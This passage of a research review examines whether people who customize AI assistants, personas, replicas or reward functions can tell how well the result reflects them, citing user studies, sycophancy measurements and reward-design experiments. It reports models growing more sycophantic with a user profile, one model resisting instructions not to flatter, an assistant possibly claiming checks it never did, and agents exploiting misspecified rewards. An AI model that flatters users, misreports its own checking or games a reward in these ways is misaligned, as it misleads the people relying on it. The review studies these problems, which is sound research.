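This is sometimes a gain in self-understanding. A man who had objected to automatic control of his appliances read his agent's answer and realized that he objected to other people controlling them, but was happy to use smart controls himself. His new view explains the old one and makes it more precise. But the participant who had mentioned television accepted an answer that weakened the original opinion, and it is hard to tell whether this participant had reconsidered or preferred to sound kinder.

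*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) examined such changes more closely. Twenty employees of a large organization rated themselves on 92 statements about how they communicate at work. An OpenAI model rated them on the same statements, using 90 days of their meeting transcripts and messages. The employees then reviewed the results trait by trait, with quotations from their own conversations as evidence.

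In 411 of these reviews, participants adopted the AI's score 31 times and settled on something in between 42 times, which together make up about 18 per cent. They rejected the AI's score 142 times. Some who changed their scores had learned something, such as the participant who decided after seeing the examples that they had underestimated how much they talked. Others concluded that they had been too harsh on themselves when the AI rated their communication as clear and well structured.

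The second kind of change deserves more suspicion. The AI rated people's preciseness, which includes how structured and thoughtful their communication is, an average of 1.7 points higher on a five-point scale than they did. Shang and colleagues attribute this partly to people editing their professional messages and writing them for a purpose. They also found that the AI tended to overrate desirable traits in general. If it gives nearly everyone a flattering score, a person who accepts theirs may not have learned anything about themselves.

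Those employees could at least check the AI's claims against things they had said. Participants in the energy study had only a fluent answer to consider, and Wu found that people readily defend an answer they had rejected when it is presented as their choice. Approval straight after reading is therefore weak evidence of insight. Stronger evidence would be the person giving the new answer again some weeks later, without seeing the agent's version.

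### Limits of the energy study

The study had no comparison group of people who rated agents they had not helped to refine, so it cannot show that participation caused the gap between people's approval and their agents' performance. People might have been just as pleased to be represented by an agent they had not refined, as their warm reception of the provisional descriptions suggests.

The counts come from 12 participants, so they illustrate what can happen but not how often, and Fell warns against using them to estimate an effect size. All the agents ran on one model because of data-protection rules. Fell conducted the interviews, operated the model, coded the transcripts and judged how positive the closing comments were. Participants may have been reluctant to criticize an agent to the researcher who had just spent an hour building it with them.

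The rating also did not measure how accurate participants expected their agents to be. Someone can strongly agree that an agent did a good job and still expect it to get about a quarter of new questions wrong. The study therefore supports the claim that many participants thought highly of agents that performed unevenly, but it does not measure how far participants' expectations differed from the agents' actual accuracy. Despite their high approval, participants expected to use their agents as advisers at first, without letting them act alone.

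Participants' own inconsistency may explain some of the mismatches, especially as few of them had settled views on household energy. For this reason, Fell does not treat the survey answers as the truth about what participants wanted. But random inconsistency should produce mismatches in both directions, and on car charging they were all in the same direction. It also wouldn't explain why no agent ever chose the neutral option. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence of a fault in the agents than any single mismatch is.

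Because participants never saw the results for the new scenarios, the study does not show whether they would have lowered their opinions.

### Replicas that people could compare with themselves

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, did let people see such comparisons. They asked 88 US crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, about their backgrounds and attitudes. GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. When the model was more than 75 per cent confident, the system filled in the answer, but workers saw it only after answering the question themselves.

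The predictions were off by an average of 0.97 points where the system filled in the answer and 1.22 points overall, which implies an error of about 1.5 points on the questions it left to the workers. Workers therefore saw the predictions that were more accurate on average. Even so, their opinions were moderate. About 61 per cent said that the replica often matched their choices, and 32 per cent said that it sometimes did. Only 6 per cent trusted it fully, and 25 per cent did not trust it at all.

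This is a much less favorable reception than the energy agents received. One possible reason is that nobody fixed a wrong prediction and tried again after a worker saw it. But other differences could also explain it: the workers hadn't written anything, the model was older, and just over half of the workers relied on crowd work as their main income. Someone may distrust a replica that could take over their job, no matter how well it matches them.

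An average error of about one point may also sound better than it is. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used two measures in 19 pre-registered studies to compare people with replicas built from their earlier survey answers. Accuracy is one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so an average error of one point on a seven-point scale gives 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The crowd workers' replicas had an overall accuracy of about 0.80. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have replicas that do the same.

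*Who are you?* (2026) notes that a model "can match a population while missing the person". A replica that answered 4 to every question on a seven-point scale could never be wrong by more than three points, so its accuracy could not fall below 0.5. If many people gave moderate answers, it would score far higher without showing who held which view. Actual replicas have some of this weakness. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the average correlation between people's answers and those of their replicas was only 0.20 across 164 outcomes.

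Replicas do not always perform this badly. Ye and colleagues also cite simulations based on two-hour interviews. These matched people's answers to a general social survey 73 per cent of the time, while the people themselves repeated about 80 per cent of their answers two weeks later. More information from the person can evidently help, at least on familiar survey questions.

People can rate a replica highly without having helped to write it. *CogniPair* (2025) gathered information about participants' personalities through a game-like series of choices. Twenty people then watched recordings of their replicas on simulated speed dates and rated the faithfulness of their behaviour at 5.6 out of 7. Ten others watched theirs in job interviews and rated it at 5.8. Participants agreed with the replicas' choices 74 per cent of the time in the dating study and 81 per cent in the interview study.

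Those figures pair perceived faithfulness with a measure of agreement, but the two may not be independent. People who have just watched a convincing version of themselves make a choice may be more likely to agree with that choice. Speed-dating choices are also usually yes or no, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

### Sounding right and judging right

An owner can recognize a familiar tone after a sentence or two, but needs many answers to find out whether an agent shares their judgment. Ye and colleagues tested tone and judgment separately. They built replicas of 710 people from recorded video calls with strangers, then asked each replica how much it liked someone its owner had met in a different call. The replicas' ratings correlated with their owners' at about 0.23. When two people had met, the replicas identified which of them liked the other more in only 53 or 54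 per cent of pairs, little better than chance.

Changing the replicas to talk more like their owners did not improve predictions in a planned test and made them worse in a later exploratory one. The methods were clumsy, and many of the altered replicas repeated whole sentences, which the real people never did, so a better imitation might not make predictions worse. The owners never met or rated their replicas, but the result suggests that a more familiar voice might mislead people by making a replica seem more aligned while its judgment stayed the same or got worse.

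Shang and colleagues asked 20 participants to rank three AI replies for each of ten workplace situations, such as responding to a colleague who questioned their approach. The participants did not know how the AI had produced the replies.

| Information behind the reply | Ranked first | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's profile of the person, with examples from their messages | 42.5% | 3.33 |
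| Nothing about the person | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| The person's own ratings of their style | 25.0% | 2.95 |

Replies based on people's descriptions of themselves came last, although they were not reliably worse than the generic ones. Filling in 92 ratings is a limited form of specification, and the AI's profile had the advantage of real examples. Still, the result suggests that an honest self-description may not make an assistant sound like the person it describes. One participant disliked a personalized reply because it was "the wrong personal".

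These ratings measure how well the replies suited people who could not tell which ones they had helped to shape. As with *PRISM-X*, researchers could look for a participation effect by showing people the labels, some of them false, and asking them to rate the replies again.

### Agents that argue on their owners' behalf

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where agents debate for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join debates by itself. Opinions that agents wrote from these notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase.

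Agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, produced equally uniform opinions. This makes it less likely that the uniformity of the energy agents was specific to GPT-5. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. A person who keeps adding to a description may reasonably feel that the agent knows them better, even though its opinions on new topics remain close to everyone else's. Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the benefit of those interviews is uncertain.

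Users of the site could edit anything their agent had written, and a weekly email pointed out the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Some of the rest may have read the opinions and approved of them, and others may never have looked. The figure measures how little people checked, which is a form of reliance, but it doesn't establish what they believed.

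*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which agents gave 746 people a three-question interview and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents about how to divide an AI safety budget. When asked directly, participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said.

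That is an impression, and nobody independently checked how accurate each agent was. A companion experiment with simulated people shows why a check matters. The final budgets overlapped by 75 per cent with the preferences of a simulated person whose agent had taken part, and by 69 per cent with those of simulated people whose agents had not. Someone who saw a 75 per cent match might credit their agent with all of it, though having an agent there added only about six percentage points. Real people may differ more than simulated ones, however, and a group's budget is not the same as what one agent argued for.

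The human participants' preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 13.9 percentage points after agents argued on their behalf and 15.4 after they joined the discussion themselves. Some of this change is probably ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated out because no group simply answered twice. The larger shift after direct discussion suggests that taking part changed some minds. An agent that faithfully defended a person's original budget would therefore no longer have matched that person's views exactly by the end.

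### Agents that bargain

When an agent trades for its owner, researchers can measure the result in money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should negotiate. Their answers became the agents' instructions, and the agents then traded real belongings without consulting anyone. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had matched his taste exactly, but he was unlikely to buy a second one himself, so an agent can predict what its owner likes and still serve him badly.

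Anthropic ran the market four times with the same instructions. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Across the four runs, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were substantial relative to the median price of $12.

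Participants saw the results of all four runs but did not know which model had represented them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated individual deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's purchases and sales and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

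The instructions people gave had less effect on prices than the choice of model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the instruction made no reliable difference. Instructions about style could work very well, though. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent wrote its listings and offers in that voice. An owner who saw this would have clear evidence that the agent had followed instructions, but none that it had negotiated a good price.

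The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading mostly inexpensive things. All of them had given their agents instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people who hadn't helped set up their agents would have been better at noticing a bad deal.

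## Interviews and surveys of people who customize assistants and personas

Most of the people described so far helped specify a system because a researcher asked them to, and many never used it again. People who customize an assistant for themselves decide what to change and then use the result, often for months. Researchers have asked them why they customized it, whether they trust it and whether it feels like theirs. None of the studies of customizers below checked how often the assistant did what its owner wanted.

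### What customizers wanted

Skjuve and colleagues collected their 169 accounts through an online questionnaire between November 2025 and April 2026. They recruited people in the US and UK through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Of 1,071 respondents, they kept the 213 who said they had customized an AI in a lasting way, for example with standing instructions or a character of their own. They dropped 44 of these who had misunderstood the question or seemed to have used AI to answer it. The remaining accounts averaged about 200 words, and the researchers sorted them into themes.

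| Reason for customizing | Participants |
|---|---|
| More useful help with less effort | 83% |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% |
| Trust and reliability | 24% |
| More disagreement and honest criticism | 19% |
| A more human or more machine-like manner | 14% |
| Creativity or fun | 14% |
| An extension of the user's own thinking | 10% |

Most people gave several reasons, and the percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted the answers. Only people who gave the last reason came close to asking for a stand-in. The majority wanted an assistant that served them better, and 79 per cent said that customizing had improved its practical support. One participant reported "accuracy rates of over 90 percent" for a customized system, with no explanation of how they had measured this.

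### Trust that comes from setting the rules

Several participants felt more confident in their assistant's answers because they had defined its tone, values, sources or boundaries. This confidence may be partly justified, since a standing instruction can make an assistant more predictable, and one participant valued not having to explain the same thing every time. Another had told the assistant to "double check and triple check its answers" against credible sources. That instruction might lead a model with web search to cite pages the user can read, but a model without it may write that it has checked without having done so.

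Skjuve and colleagues warn that the extra trust may not reflect better performance: "A better-behaved system is not necessarily a more accurate one." Some popular customizations could make accuracy worse. They cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm made them less accurate and more likely to affirm users' mistaken beliefs. Asking for warmth in a prompt is a much lighter intervention than training, so it may reduce accuracy less, but a user who wants both warmth and accuracy may be making conflicting requests.

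The researchers also use "pseudo-autonomy" for the experience of controlling an assistant whose provider still determines much of what it does. Users can struggle to tell which behaviour comes from their own settings. One participant tried to stop a model from flattering them and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". Flattery is easy to notice, so this person knew that the instruction had failed, but someone who had asked the model to weigh evidence carefully might never notice a similar failure.

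In 41 per cent of cases, the assistant helped with its own customization. Some participants asked it to suggest improvements to their instructions, and one reasoned that "The AI know more about itself than I do". A model can make an instruction clearer, but it may not be able to predict how that instruction will change its behaviour, and its approval of the wording could give the user false assurance.

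A sizeable group said that customizing had not changed what they thought the system was. One wrote that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system". Another made the assistant less friendly to feel more in control. These accounts suggest that customizing does not always create attachment, but they concern people's relationship with the assistant, and someone can overrate a tool without being fond of it. The participant who wanted a less friendly assistant also said that using it felt like "a conversation in my own head". Solomon's customization bias appeared in people who were choosing baseball statistics, a task unlikely to create attachment.

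### What self-reports can establish

Accounts like these are good evidence of how people judge whether an assistant suits them. People mention consistency, a familiar tone, cited sources and fewer corrections. An experimenter who had never talked to customizers might have measured something customizers don't care about. The accounts also show that after customizing an assistant in much the same way, some people see a companion and others see a configured program.

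These interviews and surveys cannot show whether participants' beliefs about their assistants are accurate or whether customizing caused them. Participants compared their customized assistant with an ordinary one from memory. They may have used the two for different tasks or at different times, while providers were updating the models. Skjuve and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reconstructed their reasons afterwards.

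The sample probably also leans towards satisfied users, because people who had tried custom instructions once and forgotten about them were less likely to report lasting customization. The questions may have encouraged praise too. One asked about the best part of being able to customize an AI, and none of the 11 that the researchers analysed asked about the worst.

In two experiments, researchers chose which participants customized. *Tailoring Your AI Friend*, a yoked experiment that the social scientist Jin Chen summarizes on a project page, found that customizing a chatbot had positive indirect effects on people's view of it, their enjoyment and their intention to use it again, through factors such as a sense of control and feeling that the chatbot resembled them. Indirect means that customizing went with a stronger feeling, which in turn went with a better opinion. Such an effect can exist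 even if the two groups' overall opinions hardly differ.

In the other experiment, *Shorter and Simpler*, 194 people discussed four health topics with Google's Gemini. Some could modify its replies, for example by making them shorter, some had to, and the rest couldn't. According to *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, a summary of the same work, customizing increased people's sense of control, which made Gemini seem more credible but also made people more inclined to check its facts. This complicates the worry about inflated trust, because people can find a source more credible and still intend to verify it. But people may not follow through on a stated intention to check health information, whereas Solomon measured what people did with advice.

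### Agreement as a rival explanation

People may feel that a chatbot resembles them for reasons unrelated to having customized it. Those who set up an assistant often give it their own values and priorities, and they may then trust it because it agrees with them. If so, they would also trust an assistant with the same opinions that someone else had set up.

Eder and colleagues tested the effect of agreement without any customization. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK and measured each person's opinion on one of five subjects, such as higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research. Each person then discussed the subject with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert, choosing both at random. Afterwards, participants rated the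 assistant on five-point scales and gave their opinions again.

People whose opinions were one standard deviation closer to the assistant's side trusted it about 0.22 standard deviations more. They also rated its competence 0.19 standard deviations higher and their satisfaction 0.16 higher. These effects are modest, with agreement accounting for only about 5 per cent of the differences in trust, but a few minutes' conversation on one subject was enough to produce them.

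It can be reasonable to think better of an adviser who reaches what you believe is the right answer. If you are confident that the rich should pay more tax, an assistant that argues for this has got one question right by your standards. In this experiment, however, a random instruction to the same model determined the assistant's opinion, so the opinion contained no information about the assistant's competence. Participants could not have known that, but people who write their own opinion into a persona know where it came from, so they have less excuse for treating the persona's agreement as evidence.

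Participants also rated agreeing assistants as more similar to themselves. This was the measure closest to perceived alignment, and the impression was accurate on the topic under discussion. A calibration gap would depend on whether people expected the assistant to agree with them on other topics, which Eder and colleagues did not ask.

The experiment also shows that people can misjudge how much an assistant influences them. They found agreeing assistants more persuasive, but their opinions moved more after a conversation with one that disagreed. Some of that movement may be statistical, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, and here a milder answer would count as a move towards the assistant that disagreed. Even so, how persuasive people found an assistant was a poor guide to how much their opinions changed.

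Sharing a personality with the assistant did not have the same effect as sharing an opinion. Introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did and thought it less competent, while both groups rated the extroverted one about equally. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. The result makes it unlikely that people like an assistant whenever it resembles them. Someone who gives a persona their own quiet manner might like its opinions but find it hard to talk to.

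Agreement also can't explain everything Skjuve and colleagues heard. Nearly a fifth of their participants had customized an assistant to challenge them, and some trusted it because it would tell them they were wrong. But people may not reward the criticism they want. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations.

### When a model knows about its user

An assistant may also become more agreeable as it receives information about its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, and each student sent an average of 90 queries. The researchers then gave five models personal problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the person had behaved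 badly.

Each model answered with no information about a student, with the student's past conversations, or with a memory profile, which summarized facts about the student from those conversations. Another model classified whether each reply suggested that the person asking had done anything wrong, and its classifications matched the majority of three human judges 81.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of replies that did not suggest any wrongdoing, and how many percentage points each kind of information added to that share.

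| Model | No information | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No reliable change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The profiles contained less information than the conversations, yet they had a much larger effect in three models. They came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts. Conversations unrelated to the student also made some models more agreeable, by up to 15 points, so not all of the change came from knowing the user. The models are old, and the newest, GPT-5.1, did not become more agreeable with either kind of information. This kind of sycophancy therefore depends on the model and the method of personalization,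 and developers can reduce it.

The researchers looked separately at whether models reflected users' political views. For each of ten subjects, such as immigration and healthcare, students read two explanations of a possible policy in random order, one written with access to their past conversations and one without. They rated how similar each was to their own views on a four-point scale. On average, access to the conversations made no reliable difference, but it did when the model could infer what a student thought. Explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher when the model inferred a student's politics very accurately than when it could not infer any views.

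GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 3.22 out of 4, above "somewhat similar", without knowing anything about the student. Knowing about the student therefore added little compared with the similarity people saw anyway. A user who had just entered a page of personal details might easily credit those details for the whole score.

### Personas that state their makers' views

Together, the two experiments suggest how a persona could mislead the person who wrote it, although neither tested a persona that someone had written. Suppose the woman with the survey agent writes in its instructions that she wants higher taxes on the rich, so the model doesn't have to infer this opinion. When she asks about a new wealth tax, the agent supports it for reasons she likes. If she reacts as Eder and colleagues' participants did, she will trust the agent more and think it more competent. She may also conclude that it understands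 how she thinks, although it has only applied a sentence she gave it.

That answer is still correct for a stand-in and would count towards measured alignment. But it would be a mistake to expect similar success on subjects the page doesn't cover, where the agents of Fell's participants were often wrong.

The agent might also agree with her only because she gave her own answer first, rather than because it learned her views from the page. She won't be there to lead it when it answers surveys for her, so she would learn more by reading its answer before giving hers, especially on a question where she disagrees with people who otherwise share her politics.

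This also creates a problem for yoked experiments. If a left-wing participant writes a persona and a right-wing partner receives it, the writer will probably trust it more, even if writing has no effect on trust. The difference would look like a participation effect. Researchers can avoid this by pairing people with similar opinions, as Solomon did with baseball statistics, and by asking the partner how well the persona reflects the writer's views instead of the partner's own.

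Customization and similarity may also strengthen each other. In *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (2023), a preregistered experiment with 401 people, a voice assistant gave out misinformation about COVID-19. People who had customized the assistant found it more credible when they felt its voice was similar to their own. When the system did the matching automatically, similarity could instead make people resist what it said. People may be less suspicious of a resemblance they created than of one a company created for them, though the experiment tested similarity of voice and personality, and similarity of opinions might work differently.

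### Feeling that the output is one's own

People who write prompts often describe the result as theirs, a feeling researchers call psychological ownership. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had people write short stories themselves or write prompts of various lengths for a model to turn into stories. Participants felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts, and their comments suggest they had thought harder and added more of the plot. When Joshi and Vogel made people hold down the submit button longer for short prompts, people wrote more.

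More effort may explain the stronger feeling. But a longer prompt also puts more of the writer's material into the story, and Joshi and Vogel think the greater similarity between prompt and story explains part of the result. The effects of authorship and fit are hard to separate here, as they were with the self-designed skis.

People can feel strong ownership of something they made with AI even when it doesn't match what they had in mind. Writers interviewed for *TombWriter* (2026), a study of a tool for writing fiction with AI, distinguished between owning a story and hearing their own voice in it. One called a story "technically mine" but felt that the characters no longer spoke or acted as they had in the writer's head. This writer would have scored fairly high on a questionnaire about ownership but low on a question about perceived alignment.

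In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. The 64 usable responses came largely from well-educated, heavy users of AI. Some respondents felt more ownership after a model had done badly. One attributed this to having to create the work themselves "because AI failed so horribly", and said the failure had shown them what they didn't want. Feelings of ownership depended most on who had led the process. People who had only approved a model's suggestions tended to disown the result, however closely they had read it.

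Respondents were also less sure that, without AI, they could have done the task that felt like theirs. Only 42 per cent said "definitely yes", compared with 63 per cent for the other task. Two had used AI to illustrate stories they could not draw themselves. Someone in that position may know exactly what picture they wanted and still be unable to see faults that an illustrator would notice. Wei and colleagues ask whether an expert's criticism would change how such a person felt.

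Experiments on personalized writing tools have found opposite effects on ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), adapting suggestions to a writer's style raised felt ownership by about 0.43 points, and writers used about 5 percentage points more of the AI's text. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a tool that used passages people had highlighted while reading lowered average ownership from 4.8 to 3.7. The results may differ because the first tool copied people's style and the second guessed their interests. People relied more on the AI in both experiments, so their sense of ownership would not have predicted how much of its text they accepted.

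Some respondents to Wei and colleagues had given a model samples of their writing and detailed rules about tone. They said they kept ownership of the output, and one described it as "consistent with my voice after much training of this project". Others found that personalization had limits and that their own point of view still disappeared. Wei and colleagues ask whether these elaborate set-ups are as distinctive and effective as their makers believe, and how people would react if they learned that theirs closely resembled everyone else's.

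Other people also see work produced with a personalized model as more the user's own. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* asked members of the public in four countries about a fictional character who had used a standard language model, a personalized one or none. In every country except China, people gave the character more credit for a good outcome with the personalized model than with the standard one. Someone who has customized an assistant may therefore be told by others that its output is their own, which could support the same belief whether or not the model reflects them well.

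Ownership might affect judgments of alignment by changing how people react to errors. Skjuve and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it made a mistake. A forgiving user could still notice mistakes and accurately predict how often the assistant will fail. But a user who excuses each error as a one-off has little reason to revise the instructions or lower their expectations of the assistant.

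## Whether specifiers can tell if their specification worked

A user can forgive or correct an error only after noticing it. Researchers have studied whether people notice when specifications written as reward functions, logical rules or prompts fail. Most of these studies measured whether a specification did what someone wanted, or whether people could tell a good one from a bad one. Only a few also measured how confident people were.

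### A prompt that passes three tests

Suppose a man instructs an AI assistant to accept meeting invitations from his manager and to decline any for after 5 p.m. He tests it on three invitations, and it answers each one as he would. A week later, it gets a fourth one wrong.

| Invitation | His answer | Instructions that apply | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, 10 a.m. | Accept | Manager | Accept |
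| Colleague, 6 p.m. | Decline | Time limit | Decline |
| Client, 5.30 p.m. | Decline | Time limit | Decline |
| Manager, 6 p.m. | Decline | Both, and they conflict | Accept |

He collects his daughter from nursery every evening, so for him the time limit has no exceptions. He never wrote that down, and his tests could not have revealed the omission because only one instruction applied to each invitation. An assistant that always put the manager first and one that always kept to the time limit would both have passed all three tests.

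The man probably thought of his test cases while thinking about his rules, so he tested situations he had already provided for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in systems that learn from numerical scores. Designers picture certain scenarios and make sure the scores produce the right behaviour in those, but the system later encounters others, such as a new type of terrain.

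Three successes would be weak evidence even if he had picked the invitations at random. An assistant that answers 70 per cent of invitations correctly has a 34 per cent chance of getting all three right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Revising the prompt makes the evidence weaker still. If he rewrites it after every failure and stops when all three cases pass, his final score will be three out of three however good or bad the prompt is. Suppose none of his revisions helps and every version has a 70 per cent chance of getting each case right. The chance that at least one of the first four versions passes all three is 1 − (1 − 0.7³)⁴, or 81 per cent. He might not need to change the wording at all. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different replies on different attempts. Fell's participants also saw their agents' answers improve after revisions, on the same scenarios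 that had prompted those revisions.

In machine learning, overfitting means adjusting something until it suits the cases at hand better than the wider range of cases it will face.

### Experts who tuned rewards for a simple game

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn the highest total reward, so whoever writes the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, specifies what the system should pursue. People usually write reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving projects whose researchers described their process.

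Booth and colleagues watched 30 people specify a task for an AI agent. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. They had an hour to train the agent, which moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its task was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants specified this by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

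One participant chose these:

| Agent's state | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1.0 |

The agent's best strategy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the numbers look like a sensible ranking of the four states. The agent maximizes its total reward, and it can collect 0.3 on most steps by staying at the water and drinking. If it goes to eat, it earns more for a while, then gets thirsty and has to walk back, losing up to 1.0 per step. Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent ranked the states in this way at some point, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

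The location of the food and water also mattered. When they were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 experts had therefore submitted a reward function that worked in the easier layouts but failed in the hardest ones. One of them had pointed out during the session that rewarding an agent for being hungry but not thirsty could make it stay at the water. That expert's own reward function had this fault, which only appeared when the food was far away.

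The experts had chances to discover such faults, because the food and water moved to random corners every time they trained a new agent. But only a third of the layouts put the food and water in opposite corners, so an expert who trained three agents, the minimum the researchers required, had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing such a layout.

Some participants also tried a better reward function than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues examined 22 people who had tried several reward functions and whose final one worked in the easier layouts. For 15 of them, an earlier attempt did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. In one case, the earlier reward function kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps of training, and the submitted one for about 1,000. This count may exaggerate the problem, because a final reward function was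 classed as overfitted if any earlier attempt beat it with any of the algorithms. Participants had also chosen their own algorithms and settings, and their final reward functions may have suited those better.

The researchers offered a bonus for the best agents, so participants had a reason to submit something that worked. The study shows that specifiers with relevant training often miss faults in their own work. But the researchers did not ask participants how confident they were, so we can't tell whether they believed their work had no faults.

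### Comparing a reward with someone's preferences

Part of the difficulty is that people can't easily see what a set of numbers implies. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested a score meant to help, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of several possible behaviours with the ranking implied by a reward function. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs of behaviours that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

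Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function favours it over a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. If they agree with the reward function about the other five of the six possible pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Each reward seems reasonable, and the fault shows only when someone calculates the average for a dangerous driver.

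In the experiment, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for the food-and-water game. They had to satisfy a supposed expert who had ranked 12 examples of the agent's behaviour. They picked the function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, where guessing would have scored 50, and 93 to 95 per cent of the time with it. Six of the 11 spent longer choosing without the coefficient and still did worse.

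These participants hadn't written the reward functions they were judging, so pride in their own work cannot explain their errors. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune a reward function themselves. They adjusted eight weights for a simulated spacecraft meant to land on a pad. They could watch pairs of video clips, see which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and check whether their weights favoured the same one. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

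The participants adjusted their reward functions until they were satisfied, on average 50 times without the coefficient and 44 times with it. The researchers then trained agents on the final versions. Spacecraft reached the pad on 63 per cent of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20 per cent for the group without it. The published average and standard error for the latter group imply that one of its five members wrote a reward function that worked nearly every time, while the other four wrote ones that hardly ever worked.

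The four may have suspected this. People without the coefficient rated their own performance as less successful, although they might have felt more confident if they had seen a high score. They also never saw an agent trained on their weights, because training takes too long for a study session. The expert's preferences they were trying to satisfy came from one of the researchers, and specifying what someone else wants may be harder than specifying what one wants oneself.

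### Faults that do not show

Watching the finished system doesn't always reveal a fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write reward functions for simulated robots, train the robots, and revise the functions based on the results. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether they had completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed fairly closely with the benchmark's own scores for simple tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78), but much less for robots that care for patients (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26).

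One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Someone watching a video cannot see force. The benchmark scores were no more reliable, since a humanoid could score well at walking while flailing wildly or hopping backwards. Two raters are too few to measure how often people miss such problems, but the arm example holds regardless of how many raters there were.

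### Checking logical rules

Logical rules have exact meanings, so people might find them easier to check than prompts or rewards. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed people can interpret such rules. None had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to each judge 30 sets of rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag. For each set, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether the rules allowed the team to lose or ruled out every plan. Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems.

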